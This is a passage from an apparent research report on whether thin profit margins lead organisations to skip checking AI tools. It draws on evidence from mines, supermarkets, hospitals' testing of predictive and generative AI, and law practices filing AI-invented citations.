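Higher profits can also make safety worse, because safety work takes time away from production. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in US metal mines. It combined quarterly world prices for 16 metals over three decades with each mine's records of injuries, working hours and inspections. World price changes depend little on how a particular mine treats its workers, so this is a fairly clean test.

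When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1 per cent, its workers put in 0.33 per cent more hours the next quarter, and injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15 per cent. At that rate, a 20 per cent price rise would mean about 3 per cent more injuries per worker. Routine inspections also found more safety violations. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, increased too, so a change in reporting can't explain the result. New recruits can't explain it either, since injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months.

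Charles and colleagues explain this by the cost of lost output. Stopping a machine for repairs or sending workers on a training course costs more when the ore is worth more. To separate this effect from that of having more cash, they looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. If the price of silver rises, a company that also owns a gold mine has more money to spend there, but an hour of lost work at the gold mine costs no more than before. When the price of one metal rose, injuries fell at the same company's mines for other metals. More cash did make mines safer, but when a mine's own metal rose in price, the pressure to produce outweighed that effect.

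Private equity buyouts are a different exception. A private equity firm typically borrows heavily to buy a company, and the company it buys ends up with the debt. Even so, *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workplace injuries fell by 11.1 to 15.0 per cent at listed companies bought between 1997 and 2007. The study compared injuries in the four years before and after each buyout with those at workplaces of similar size in the same industry. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations after buyouts, which suggests that the new owners were not just hiding injuries.

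Executives told the researchers that the new owners had concentrated on the main business and monitored every level of it more closely. Injuries fell less after the buyouts that used the most debt, which fits the earlier finding that debt harms safety, but better management seems to have more than offset that harm. Private equity firms may choose companies whose problems are easy to fix, however, so the results don't show that new owners would improve indebted companies in general.

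Cohn and colleagues also cite research by Bernstein and Sheen, who found that restaurants got better health ratings after buyouts. Restaurants typically have thin margins, so low profits need not prevent improvement when someone is determined to make it.

### Empty shelves, late flights and product recalls

A supermarket's decision about how much stock to keep resembles a decision about safety, because extra stock costs money now, while empty shelves lose customers gradually. Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty*, measured empty shelves with the data behind the US consumer price index. Government staff collect these data by visiting shops every month to record prices, and the data show when they couldn't find a product.

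Stores owned by heavily indebted companies ran out of items 8 to 9 per cent more often, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5*, a summary from Matsa's university. If 50 of every 1,000 products would normally be missing, that means about four more. The summary describes Safeway, a large grocery chain that took on heavy loans in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. The cut saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimates it lowered long-run profits by about $68 million. This is the clearest example of a company harming itself by saving on quality, although the $68 million figure depends on his estimate of how many customers would leave.

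Tight finances have a different effect when they come from competition. A companion paper, *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa, 2011), found that competition from Walmart reduced stock shortages at large chains by about a third. Tougher competition normally leaves less room for profit, but it also gave these stores a reason to keep their shelves stocked, because a shopper who can't find ketchup can go to the shop down the road. Debt, by contrast, gave stores a reason to save cash.

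Airlines in financial trouble also let quality slip in ways passengers notice. Cohn and Wardlaw cite Phillips and Sertsios, who found that such airlines mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. A shortage of money can therefore reduce quality even when customers can see the difference.

Product recalls concern faults that customers usually can't see when they buy. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more severe recalls. They tested this using two events that cut cash flow across whole industries, and also found more recalls at companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began. Recall counts could understate the damage, because a recall happens only after someone finds a fault, and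 a company that cuts its testing may find fewer faults at first.

### Spending on quality

These studies measure what goes wrong, and only rarely what companies spend to prevent it. Cohn and Wardlaw report that companies generally don't track their spending on workplace safety, so no systematic estimates exist. In one of their examples, Patterson-UTI, an oil and gas drilling company, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, equal to 7 per cent of its income over the period. In another, the aluminium producer Alcoa spent $4 million on safety at a single plant in 1988, after three fatal accidents there. Safety specialists told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets often hindered improvements.

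Cybersecurity spending would be a closer comparison with spending on AI verification, since both pay for protection against software failures. But *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* notes that, unless a regulator requires it, firms may prefer not to disclose such spending because they fear a bad reaction. So the firms that do publish their budgets may be unusually proud of them.

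Security and software testing budgets are also hard to compare when companies state them as a share of IT spending. Suppose two retailers each have sales of $500 million. The one with the higher margin spends $10 million on IT and 8 per cent of that on security, or $800,000. The other spends $5 million on IT and 12 per cent of that on security, or $600,000. The thin-margin retailer spends a larger share of its IT budget on security but $200,000 less in total. A small company may also report a high share because some security costs are fixed. A useful survey would record sales, profit and total security spending, and compare companies of similar size.

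### How far the findings apply to AI

Of the costs in these studies, workplace safety spending is the most like a local evaluation of an AI tool. The company pays at once, the savings arrive over several years, and serious failures are rare enough that their cost is hard to estimate. Customers seldom notice a cut. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that these features make safety spending easy to cut when money is short, and the same reasoning applies to evaluating an AI scribe or monitoring its errors each month.

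Checks on AI may be even easier to cut. US employers covered by safety law must log injuries, so an employer that spends less on safety can at least see whether injuries rise. But a hospital that stops monitoring its AI scribe also stops counting the scribe's errors, so its managers could wrongly conclude that the cut did no harm.

Checking individual outputs has more in common with safety work in the mines, because it takes time from work that brings in money. Doctors at a busy, profitable clinic might skim the scribe's drafts, while doctors at a quieter, less profitable one have time to read them. If so, a rise in demand would improve a clinic's margin while reducing its checking, an effect that a study looking only at margins would miss.

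The supermarket evidence applies less well. Competition from Walmart led supermarkets to keep products in stock because shoppers could see the shelves, but patients can't see whether a hospital tested its AI scribe. A hospital that spends more on testing will therefore gain few patients from its rivals, while competition could still reduce its budget. The evidence on product recalls fits AI vendors more closely, because they also decide how much to test a product before they sell it.

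Regulation also limits the comparison with airlines. The FAA sets minimum standards and inspects airlines, which may be why Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest ones. Hospitals and law firms face no comparable inspection of how they use AI, so large ones may be more likely than large airlines to cut back on checks when profits are low.

The effect sizes also don't carry over directly. A company whose injury rate rises by 9 per cent could have cut its safety budget by much more than that, because injuries also depend on old equipment, experienced staff and luck. Most of these studies also measure debt or a change in cash, while a thin margin can last for decades. They apply more directly to a hospital whose margin has just fallen from 5 per cent to 1 than to a grocer that has always earned 2 per cent and has planned its loans and staffing around it.

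## Hospitals: the most direct evidence on margins and AI testing

US hospitals are the best place to look for a link between thin margins and AI testing because researchers can match data on both for individual hospitals. Most hospitals report their income and costs to Medicare every year, and since 2023 the American Hospital Association (AHA), a national trade body, has asked hospitals whether they test their AI tools. Researchers have found that hospitals with high margins test more often. However, testing differs much more between independent hospitals and members of hospital systems than between small and large hospitals, and in 2024 many of the less profitable hospitals had little AI to test.

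### What counts as a local evaluation

The AHA sends its technology survey to each hospital's chief executive and asks that the person who knows most about the subject fill it in. In 2023 and 2024 the questions about testing covered predictive models, which estimate how likely a patient is to develop a condition, return to hospital or miss an appointment. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the wording. Each hospital states what share of its models have been "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", with separate answers for accuracy, bias and, since 2024, monitoring after a model goes into use.

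A hospital with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could run the alarm on last year's patient records and count how many sepsis cases it caught and how many false alarms it raised. To test for bias, the hospital could compare false alarm rates across racial groups. Monitoring means repeating these counts once doctors are using the alarm.

Small hospitals have too few patients to measure a sepsis alarm's accuracy precisely, and a better margin wouldn't change that. If a hospital had 20 sepsis patients last year and the alarm caught 12, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to nearly 80 per cent. A hospital with 400 cases, of which the alarm caught 240, could narrow the range to about 55 to 65 per cent. A small hospital could get a more precise estimate by pooling its data with other hospitals.

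### Margins and testing in 2023

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues published the main study of margins and testing in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. It covered 2,425 hospitals that answered the 2023 survey. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, and 79 per cent of those used models from their electronic health record supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61 per cent had tested them locally for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias.

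According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to report both kinds of test, as were those that built their own models or belonged to a health system. Published accounts of the study give the direction of the margin effect but not its size. They also list the three characteristics side by side, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains among hospitals that are alike in the other two.

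The figures of 61 and 44 per cent understate how many hospitals did any testing. Chang and colleagues report similar shares for hospitals that had tested most or all of their models in 2023, at 63 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. Another 17 per cent had tested some or a few for accuracy, so about four in five had done at least some accuracy testing.

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, Nong and her colleagues suggested that hospitals might skip testing because of its cost or a lack of technical skill. Hospitals may also underestimate the possible harm, have no financial incentive to test, or think that nobody requires it. A richer hospital could more easily pay for a test or hire someone to run it, but extra money would not correct a mistaken view of the risk.

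The purpose of a tool also affects whether hospitals test it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common at hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients than at those that used them for outpatient follow-up or billing. Yet predictive AI has since spread fastest in billing. Chang and colleagues found that the share of predictive AI users applying it to billing rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2024.

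### Hospitals without AI

The share of hospitals using untested AI depends on how many use AI at all, as well as how many of those users test it. The table below combines two 2024 results from Chang and colleagues: the share of hospitals that used predictive AI, and the share of those users that had tested most or all of their models for accuracy. The last column multiplies the share using AI by the share of users that did not report this much testing, so it includes hospitals that had tested only some models and those that didn't know how many they had tested.

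| Hospital group | Used predictive AI | Users that tested most or all models | Used AI without this much testing, as a share of all hospitals in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| In a system | 86% | 76% | 21% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 22% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 20% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 21% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 25% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 21% |
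| Nonprofit | 80% | 72% | 22% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 12% |

Among hospitals that used AI, independent hospitals were much less likely than those in a system to have tested it thoroughly. But fewer independent hospitals used AI, so the share of all hospitals running models without thorough testing was about a fifth in both groups. The pattern is much the same when rural hospitals are compared with urban ones. In 2024, patients at poorly resourced hospitals may therefore have been no more likely than patients elsewhere to encounter a model that had not been thoroughly tested, though they were less likely to benefit from a good one.

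Unlike Chang and colleagues' study, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) breaks down the adoption of generative AI, including AI scribes, by hospital margin. It uses 2,174 hospitals' answers to the 2024 survey and margins from Medicare's 2022 cost reports, and it covers only AI built into a hospital's records system.

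| Operating margin | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Planned to later, had no plans or didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of hospitals | 34.9% | 38.8% | 26.3% |
| All other hospitals | 30.7% | 21.2% | 48.2% |

The two groups differed little in their current use of AI but more in their plans, and almost half of the less profitable hospitals were in no hurry to adopt it. This fits the idea that a hospital short of money often goes without AI instead of buying it and skipping the tests. It doesn't show that the cost of testing deterred these hospitals, because they may have been unable to pay for the software or the staff to install it.

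Much of the gap also reflects other differences between the hospitals. Everson and colleagues adjusted for size, ownership, location, teaching status, system membership, records vendor, payment arrangements and experience with predictive AI. After the adjustment, the most profitable fifth were 5.2 percentage points more likely to be using or planning to use generative AI, down from 22 before. The adjusted figure could be too low. If a thin margin is the reason a hospital has a basic records system and no experience with predictive AI, adjusting for them removes part of the margin's effect.

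### Wider adoption in 2025

Many hospitals that had been waiting then adopted AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, including tools outside the records system. Excluding those tools, the share rose from about 32 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in 2025, close to what hospitals' own plans had implied.

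After adjusting for size, system membership, records vendor and other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that the top fifth of hospitals by margin were still 12.9 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI and 10.6 points more likely to use generative AI. The generative AI gap was 5.2 points the previous year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2025 analysis counted only current use, included tools outside the records system and did not adjust for experience with predictive AI.

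Both studies compare the richest fifth of hospitals with everyone else, which is a crude way to study thin margins. KFF's *Hospital margins rebounded in 2023* reports that 39 per cent of hospitals had negative operating margins that year, 22 per cent had positive margins below 5 per cent, and 15 per cent had margins of at least 15 per cent. The lower four-fifths therefore includes both hospitals with heavy losses and some with margins around 10 per cent. A study could find a clear advantage for the richest fifth even if hospitals with 1 per cent margins behaved exactly like those with 8 per cent margins.

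As adoption spreads, more hospitals face the risk of untested AI. Richwine and colleagues found that 12 per cent of hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI, so they had no current predictive models on which to practise testing. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 8.2 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but showed no clear difference for generative AI. The most common use was the AI scribe, at 73 per cent of all hospitals.

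Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals tested these tools. In its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement*, the American Hospital Association (2025) asks hospitals whether they have information about how their AI tools were developed and tested, with separate answers for predictive and generative AI. In its 2026 questionnaire, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks about local evaluation of the two types separately and adds AI agents that complete tasks by themselves. The answers could be the first national figures on whether hospitals with thin margins test their scribes. But testing a scribe is harder to define than testing a sepsis alarm, because a clinician has to judge whether a draft note left out something important, whereas an alarm can be checked against whether the patient developed sepsis.

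### Testing and the speed of adoption

Everson and colleagues reported that in 2024, 46.7 per cent of the hospitals using predictive AI had done all three kinds of evaluation for most or all of their models. Another 32.6 per cent had not done any of the three for most of their models, although some of these hospitals had tested a few.

Hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation were less likely to be using generative AI already than hospitals that did only one. Of those that did all three, 40.2 per cent already used it and another 40.2 per cent planned to within a year. Of those that did only one, 61.1 per cent already used it and 17.6 per cent planned to within a year. Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that did all three kinds were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that did one, after adjustment.

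Everson and colleagues suggest that the thorough testers had the skills to adopt generative AI but wanted better evidence first. If so, their caution costs money and also delays the tool's benefits. More than half of the hospitals that did no thorough testing had no plans to adopt it in the coming year, probably because they lacked the staff or systems to do so.

Hospitals that took predictive AI from their records vendor were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be early users of generative AI than those that relied on other sources. Everson and colleagues conclude that adoption may depend more on a hospital's vendor and finances than on its ability to check the tools. A hospital that uses its vendor's AI scribe without testing it is relying on the vendor to have tested it.

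### Systems, vendors and data staff

The most obvious alternative to margin as an explanation for which hospitals test AI is whether they belong to a hospital system. In 2024, the share testing for accuracy was 35 percentage points higher among system hospitals than among independent ones, while the gap between the largest and smallest hospitals was only 9 points. A 40-bed hospital in a system may share a data team and a single evaluation with dozens of others, which spreads the fixed cost, while an independent hospital of the same size has to pay for everything itself.

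The gap in testing rates between systems and independent hospitals also grew from 2023 to 2024. The rate rose from 66 to 76 per cent in systems and fell from 44 to 41 per cent in independent hospitals. More independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, so the slight fall may come from new users that had not yet tested their models.

Hospital systems are not always profitable, and some of the largest nonprofit ones have thin margins. If hospitals in these thin-margin systems test AI as often as hospitals in profitable systems, scale matters more than margin. The published studies do not compare the two groups.

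The wording of the AHA's question may also explain part of the gap. A hospital can count a test that used data from its "hospital or health system". If a system tests a sepsis alarm at its large city hospital, a small rural hospital in the same system can report the alarm as evaluated, even if nobody has tested it on the rural hospital's patients. An independent hospital can count only tests that used its own data.

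The gap between records vendors is almost as large. Chang and colleagues found that 80 per cent of AI users with the market-leading vendor had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, against 52 per cent of those with other vendors. The leading vendor may make testing easier, or the hospitals that choose it may already have more staff and money. The figures are simple averages, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

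Profitable hospitals may test more because they have in-house data staff. Nong and her colleagues found more testing at hospitals that built their own models, probably because building and testing a model take similar skills. In the 2025 survey, Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals using AI, those in the top fifth by margin were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to have built some of their own predictive models, after adjusting for size, system membership and other characteristics. In *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), Nong says that hospitals with fewer resources buy their tools "off the shelf", and that such tools may not suit their patients.

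High margins may let hospitals hire data scientists, who then do the testing. If so, a study that compared only hospitals with the same number of data scientists would wrongly conclude that margins made no difference. But a large university hospital might employ data scientists for its research and also happen to be profitable. In that case, a higher margin at another hospital wouldn't produce more testing.

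A better study would follow the same hospitals over several years and check whether they test less after their margins fall. Cohn and Wardlaw used this approach to study workplace injuries. The AHA has asked about testing several years in a row, so such a study is possible. It would have to allow for errors in the margin data. KFF notes that Medicare cost reports allow only an approximate operating margin and leave out finances at the system level. A hospital that appears to be losing money may belong to a wealthy system that pays for its AI testing.

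### Self-reported testing and conflicting figures

Published figures for monitoring in 2024 range from 53 to 79 per cent, though all come from the same survey. Chang and colleagues report that 79 per cent of users monitored at least a few of their models, and 58 per cent monitored most or all of them. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also gives 58 per cent. Everson and colleagues give 53 per cent for most or all models, probably because they included hospitals whose models were not connected to their records system. These hospitals had invested less in AI and may have monitored it less.

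In 2024, 15 per cent of users were unsure whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, 21 per cent were unsure about bias and 18 per cent about monitoring. Since 82 per cent reported at least some testing for accuracy, only about 3 per cent appear to have said that their hospital had done none. Most of the hospitals that didn't report testing for accuracy are therefore ones where the respondent didn't know. That may be a sign of weak oversight, but it doesn't show that the hospital decided against testing to save money.

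Huang, Lyu and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 16.8 per cent in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who developed a model will struggle to ask how the developer tested it.

Hospitals that did report testing may have meant different things by it. One that checked 50 old cases and one that spent months studying thousands of patients could both say they had evaluated a model. The results also depend on which hospitals replied. About half answered in 2024, and Huang, Lyu and colleagues found that those that didn't were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers compensate by giving more weight to similar hospitals that did answer, but the hospitals that ignored the survey may also be the least attentive to their software.

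The five studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. All five use the AHA survey, and Jordan Everson is an author of four. Only Nong et al., using the 2023 survey, report a link between margin and testing itself. Everson et al. and Richwine et al. link margin to adoption, and the other two studies do not report results by margin.

### Harm from poorly tested tools

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which poorly tested AI harmed patients. In the best-known case, a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were. A corrected version would have selected more than two and a half times as many Black patients. A hospital could have found the problem by comparing the health of Black and white patients who received the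 same score. The error harmed patients who missed out on care and had no way of knowing why.

Conteh and colleagues also describe sepsis alarms that had not been tested well enough outside the places where they were developed. The alarms raised so many alerts that clinicians became less responsive to real signs that a patient was getting worse. Staff bore part of the burden too, in time spent on false alarms. The review does not estimate the financial cost of the harm in either case or connect it to the hospitals' finances.

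After a local check, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) decided against double-booking patients who were predicted to miss their appointments. Its records software included a tool that made these predictions so that clinics could double-book the slots. Clinicians found that the tool relied partly on ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. If both patients in a slot turned up, each would get less time with a doctor, and this would have happened most often to the patients the tool flagged. UCSF instead offered those patients flexible appointment times, telehealth visits and help with transport or childcare.

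UCSF has more expertise than most hospitals, but this check needed little of it, because the warning sign was the list of personal characteristics the tool used. A small hospital with a thin margin could ask its vendor for the same list before switching the tool on.

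## Law practices and other small buyers: who leaves AI output unchecked

Researchers know which hospitals test their AI mainly from the hospitals' own reports. The evidence about law practices is more independent. AI tools sometimes invent court cases, and an opponent or a judge may expose a lawyer who cites one without checking that it exists. Most of the lawyers exposed so far work alone or in small firms. But so do most American lawyers in private practice, and a small practice doesn't necessarily have a thin margin.

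### Who files invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began *AI Hallucination Cases* in 2025. It lists court decisions from around the world in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so it leaves out errors that no court discussed.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn used the list to find out which lawyers were involved. She took 114 US cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025 in which the court or the opposing side blamed AI for errors in a lawyer's filing. She then looked up the size of each lawyer's firm, sometimes guessing that a lawyer worked alone because the practice had no website.

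Some cases involved more than one firm, so her count comes to 129 firms and offices. Of these, 65 were sole practitioners (50.4 per cent) and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers (39.5 per cent). Eleven were larger firms, including K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers. The other two were government offices. Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, accounted for 12 of the 114 cases, including one who accounted for four within 30 days. Counting each of the five only once would barely change the percentages.

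The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, tools from Westlaw in six, and tools from Lexis in three. Westlaw and Lexis are the two big legal research services, so paying for a specialist tool didn't remove the need to check.

Pfefferkorn thinks that heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff make AI especially tempting to small practices. She also found that many of the lawyers hadn't understood that AI tools could be wrong, a problem that more money wouldn't have fixed.

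Money played a part in the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*. According to Charlotin, the lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their limited research subscription made federal cases hard to find. But when the court and their opponents questioned the citations, the lawyers could have discovered the problem by looking up a single case in a law library. Instead, they submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total.

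### How many lawyers work in small practices

Judging whether small practices check less requires knowing how many lawyers work in them. Carson and Park, in *The Lawyer Statistical Report*, counted US lawyers by size of practice in 2005. The table compares their figures for private practice with Pfefferkorn's cases, leaving out the two government offices. Some entries are ranges because Carson and Park divide firms at 20 and 50 lawyers, but Pfefferkorn divides them at 25.

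| Size of practice | Appearances in Pfefferkorn's cases | Share of appearances | Share of private lawyers, 2005 | Appearances per 100,000 lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole practitioner | 65 | 51% | 49% | 19 |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% | 25–31% | 23–29 |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3% | 4–10% | 6–15 |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 6% | 16% | 6 |

Practices with up to 25 lawyers account for about 91 per cent of the appearances, but they also employed between 74 and 80 per cent of private lawyers, so they are only moderately over-represented. Sole practitioners appear about as often as their share of private lawyers would predict, small firms appear more often than theirs would, and the largest firms appear only about a third as often.

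This gap is probably larger than it looks, because the 2005 figures are old. Among lawyers who worked in firms, the share in firms of more than 100 rose from 7 per cent in 1980 to 33 per cent in 2005. If large firms have kept growing, their seven appearances are spread over more lawyers than the table shows. The State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* also suggests that sole practitioners make up a smaller share of lawyers. It puts 21 per cent of the state's active lawyers in solo practice and 37 per cent in law firms, so about 36 per cent of those two groups work alone. If the whole country looked like California, sole practitioners would be over-represented by about 40 per cent.

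Counting practices instead of lawyers gives the opposite result. In 2005, 411 firms had more than 100 lawyers, while more than 335,000 lawyers practised alone. Large firms were about 0.1 per cent of all practices, far below their 6 per cent of appearances. But the comparison per lawyer is fairer, because a firm with 1,000 lawyers writes far more briefs than a sole practitioner does.

Ideally, the comparison would be per court filing, because much of the work at large firms, such as drafting contracts and arranging mergers, never reaches a court. If their lawyers each file half as many briefs as sole practitioners do, the gap of three to one per lawyer shrinks to about one and a half to one per brief. A new version of Lee and Willging's *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (2009) could provide better figures. The original, conducted for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency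 of the US federal courts, asked lawyers in recently closed civil cases how large their practice was and how their client paid them. A new version would also need to include state courts, which the original did not.

### Errors that nobody reports

Even a perfect count of filings wouldn't show who checks. The number of reported cases per filing, R, is the product of four shares:

R = A × E × M × D

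- A is the share of filings that a practice drafts with AI.
- E is the share of those drafts in which the AI makes a serious error.
- M is the share of faulty drafts that the practice's own checks miss.
- D is the share of filed errors that someone notices and a court writes about.

Only M measures how well a practice checks. If a large firm's staff find an invented case before they file the brief, the firm has a lower M, which is a real difference in verification even though the court record doesn't show it. But A, E and D can produce the same pattern.

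Suppose a sole practitioner and a large firm use AI equally often and both miss half of their faulty drafts. If the sole practitioner's chatbot makes a serious error in 6 per cent of drafts and the large firm's specialist tool does so in 2 per cent, the sole practitioner will file three times as many errors. This would match the gap in the table even though both check equally well.

Large firms often use different tools. Fortune (2025) describes CoCounsel, a legal AI tool sold as part of Westlaw, as popular at large firms, and Westlaw as expensive. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that even leading legal research tools gave false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Those tests are old by AI standards, and the rates may now be much lower.

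Small practices may also use AI less. According to Clio, which sells software to law firms and sponsored the research, only 8 per cent of sole practitioners and 4 per cent of small firms had adopted AI widely or universally by 2025. Most preferred tools that were easy to start using, such as ChatGPT. If small practices draft a smaller share of their filings with AI, their rate of reported errors per AI-drafted filing is even higher than the table implies. But lawyers may use AI on their own even if their firm hasn't formally adopted it. Bloomberg Law, which sells legal research tools, reports in *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) that nearly 70 per cent of the lawyers it surveyed used AI for legal research. Neither figure measures how carefully lawyers check AI output.

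The chance that someone notices an error also varies. A large firm often faces another large firm, which can afford to look up every citation. A sole practitioner in a small family dispute may face an opponent with no lawyer, so an invented case could pass unnoticed, which would make small practices' errors look rarer than they are. But a large firm that discovers a mistake after filing may have the staff to correct it before the judge writes anything.

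Most errors probably never reach Charlotin's list. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Bloomberg Law believes that errors in filings are far more common than the reported cases suggest. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

### The fall in cases during 2026

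Recent counts suggest that AI hallucinations in legal filings have begun to decline, although the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February 2026 that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases worldwide by late November. He had logged 462 for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth, which was more than half over. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions.

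Charlotin credits most of the fall to better AI, which means a lower E. Lawyers may not be checking any more carefully. Better tools could lead them to check less, because an hour of checking costs the same but finds fewer mistakes.

The mistakes that remain may also take longer to find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI's errors range from invented cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Anyone can check in seconds whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the argument requires reading it and understanding the client's position.

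### People without a lawyer

Most people who file invented citations in American courts are representing themselves. They accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's list, or 59 per cent, when Vaquill, a company that sells legal data to AI developers, analysed it in October 2026. Lawyers accounted for 587. The proportion has hardly changed in a year, since the 160 self-represented cases that Pfefferkorn left out of her analysis were 58 per cent of all the cases she excluded or included.

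People without a lawyer account for a much smaller share of lawsuits than of the entries on Charlotin's list. A paper discussed by Georgetown Law found that their share of federal filings rose from 11 per cent in 2020 to 17 per cent in 2025. Georgetown Law disputes the paper's claim that AI caused the rise, but not the figures. If their share were also 17 per cent across all the courts on Charlotin's list, they would appear there about seven times as often per filing as lawyers do. The true ratio could be quite different, since the list includes state courts.

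People who can't afford a lawyer have no budget for verification, and they can't bill a client for an hour of checking or ask a colleague to read the draft. But they have a strong reason to check, because an invented citation can damage their own case. Many of them probably check too little for their own good, not just for everyone else's. Higher fines would do little to make someone check if they believe the AI is reliable. A warning might do more, along with free tools such as those Hicks describes from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records.

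When people represent themselves in court using AI and leave its output unchecked, their opponents bear some of the cost. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, a lawyer who faces these litigants says the cases are far more expensive than usual because the litigants don't worry about how much time or money a case takes. Some answered her filings within an hour. Her client has to pay her to respond whether or not their arguments make sense. A court could order the losing side to reimburse those fees, but someone who couldn't afford a lawyer is unlikely to be able to pay.

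### Rich firms that skipped the checks

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most profitable law firms in the United States, also filed invented citations. AI Briefing, a legal newsletter, reports that they appeared in a filing connected with a forced-labour scam network. The firm had detailed AI policies, mandatory training and supervisory review, but its staff followed none of them on this filing. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell also advises OpenAI on using AI safely, so it almost certainly knew the risk.

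Consultants have made the same mistake. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The government had already published the report when an academic noticed the errors. Neither the seller, with its large staff, nor the buyer had checked the references properly.

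Firms of more than 100 lawyers made only seven of the 127 private-practice appearances in Pfefferkorn's cases, so AI Briefing goes too far when it concludes from the Sullivan & Cromwell case that the typical failure in law isn't the inexperienced sole practitioner. The two examples do show that a comfortable margin doesn't guarantee checking. A profitable firm can pay for policies and training, but someone still has to spend time checking each document, and that person may be tired or close to a deadline and has less to lose than the firm. Busy, profitable firms may even face more pressure to skip checks because every hour of work is worth more, much as metal mines had more injuries when the price of their metal rose.

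The cases involving small practices are weak evidence about margins because sole practitioners in professional services, as a group, keep far more of each dollar, before paying themselves, than a grocer or a rural hospital does. But many of the lawyers in these practices work alone, so they have no junior colleague to check citations and can't split the price of a research subscription among 50 lawyers. Both problems come from the size of the practice, and a higher margin would solve them only if it covered the cost of hiring someone.

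Margins could still matter on individual jobs. Suppose a lawyer values her time at $300 an hour and charges a fixed $1,500 for a brief that takes four hours to write. That leaves $300, enough for one hour of checking. If a thorough check takes two hours, she is better off financially stopping halfway. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge the client for the extra time, but one who is paid a share of the winnings, as plaintiffs' lawyers often are, has to absorb it. In Pfefferkorn's cases, 64 of the faulty filings came from the plaintiff's side and 35 from the defendant's, which fits the idea that fee arrangements affect checking. The difference could also arise if plaintiffs' lawyers worked in smaller firms. A researcher would have to compare firms of the same size that charge in different ways to separate the two explanations.

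### Fines and the price of a check

A brief might cite 20 cases. At $300 an hour, confirming with a free tool that they all exist could take ten minutes (half a minute each) and cost $50. Spending six minutes reading the relevant part of each case takes two hours and costs $600.

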